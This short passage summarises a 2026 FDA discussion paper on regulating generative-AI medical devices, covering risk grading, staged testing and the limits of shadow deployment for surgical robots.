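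An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 gives some idea of the agency's thinking, although it concerns devices with generative AI and is not binding. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper grades risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The device would first pass laboratory tests of its knowledge and safety, then show that it works in realistic clinical conditions. One option for the second stage is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside clinicians but nobody acts on its output. That could work well for software that gives advice, but it would reveal much less about a robot that moves instruments, because the robot's errors would not affect what it sees next, as they would in real use.
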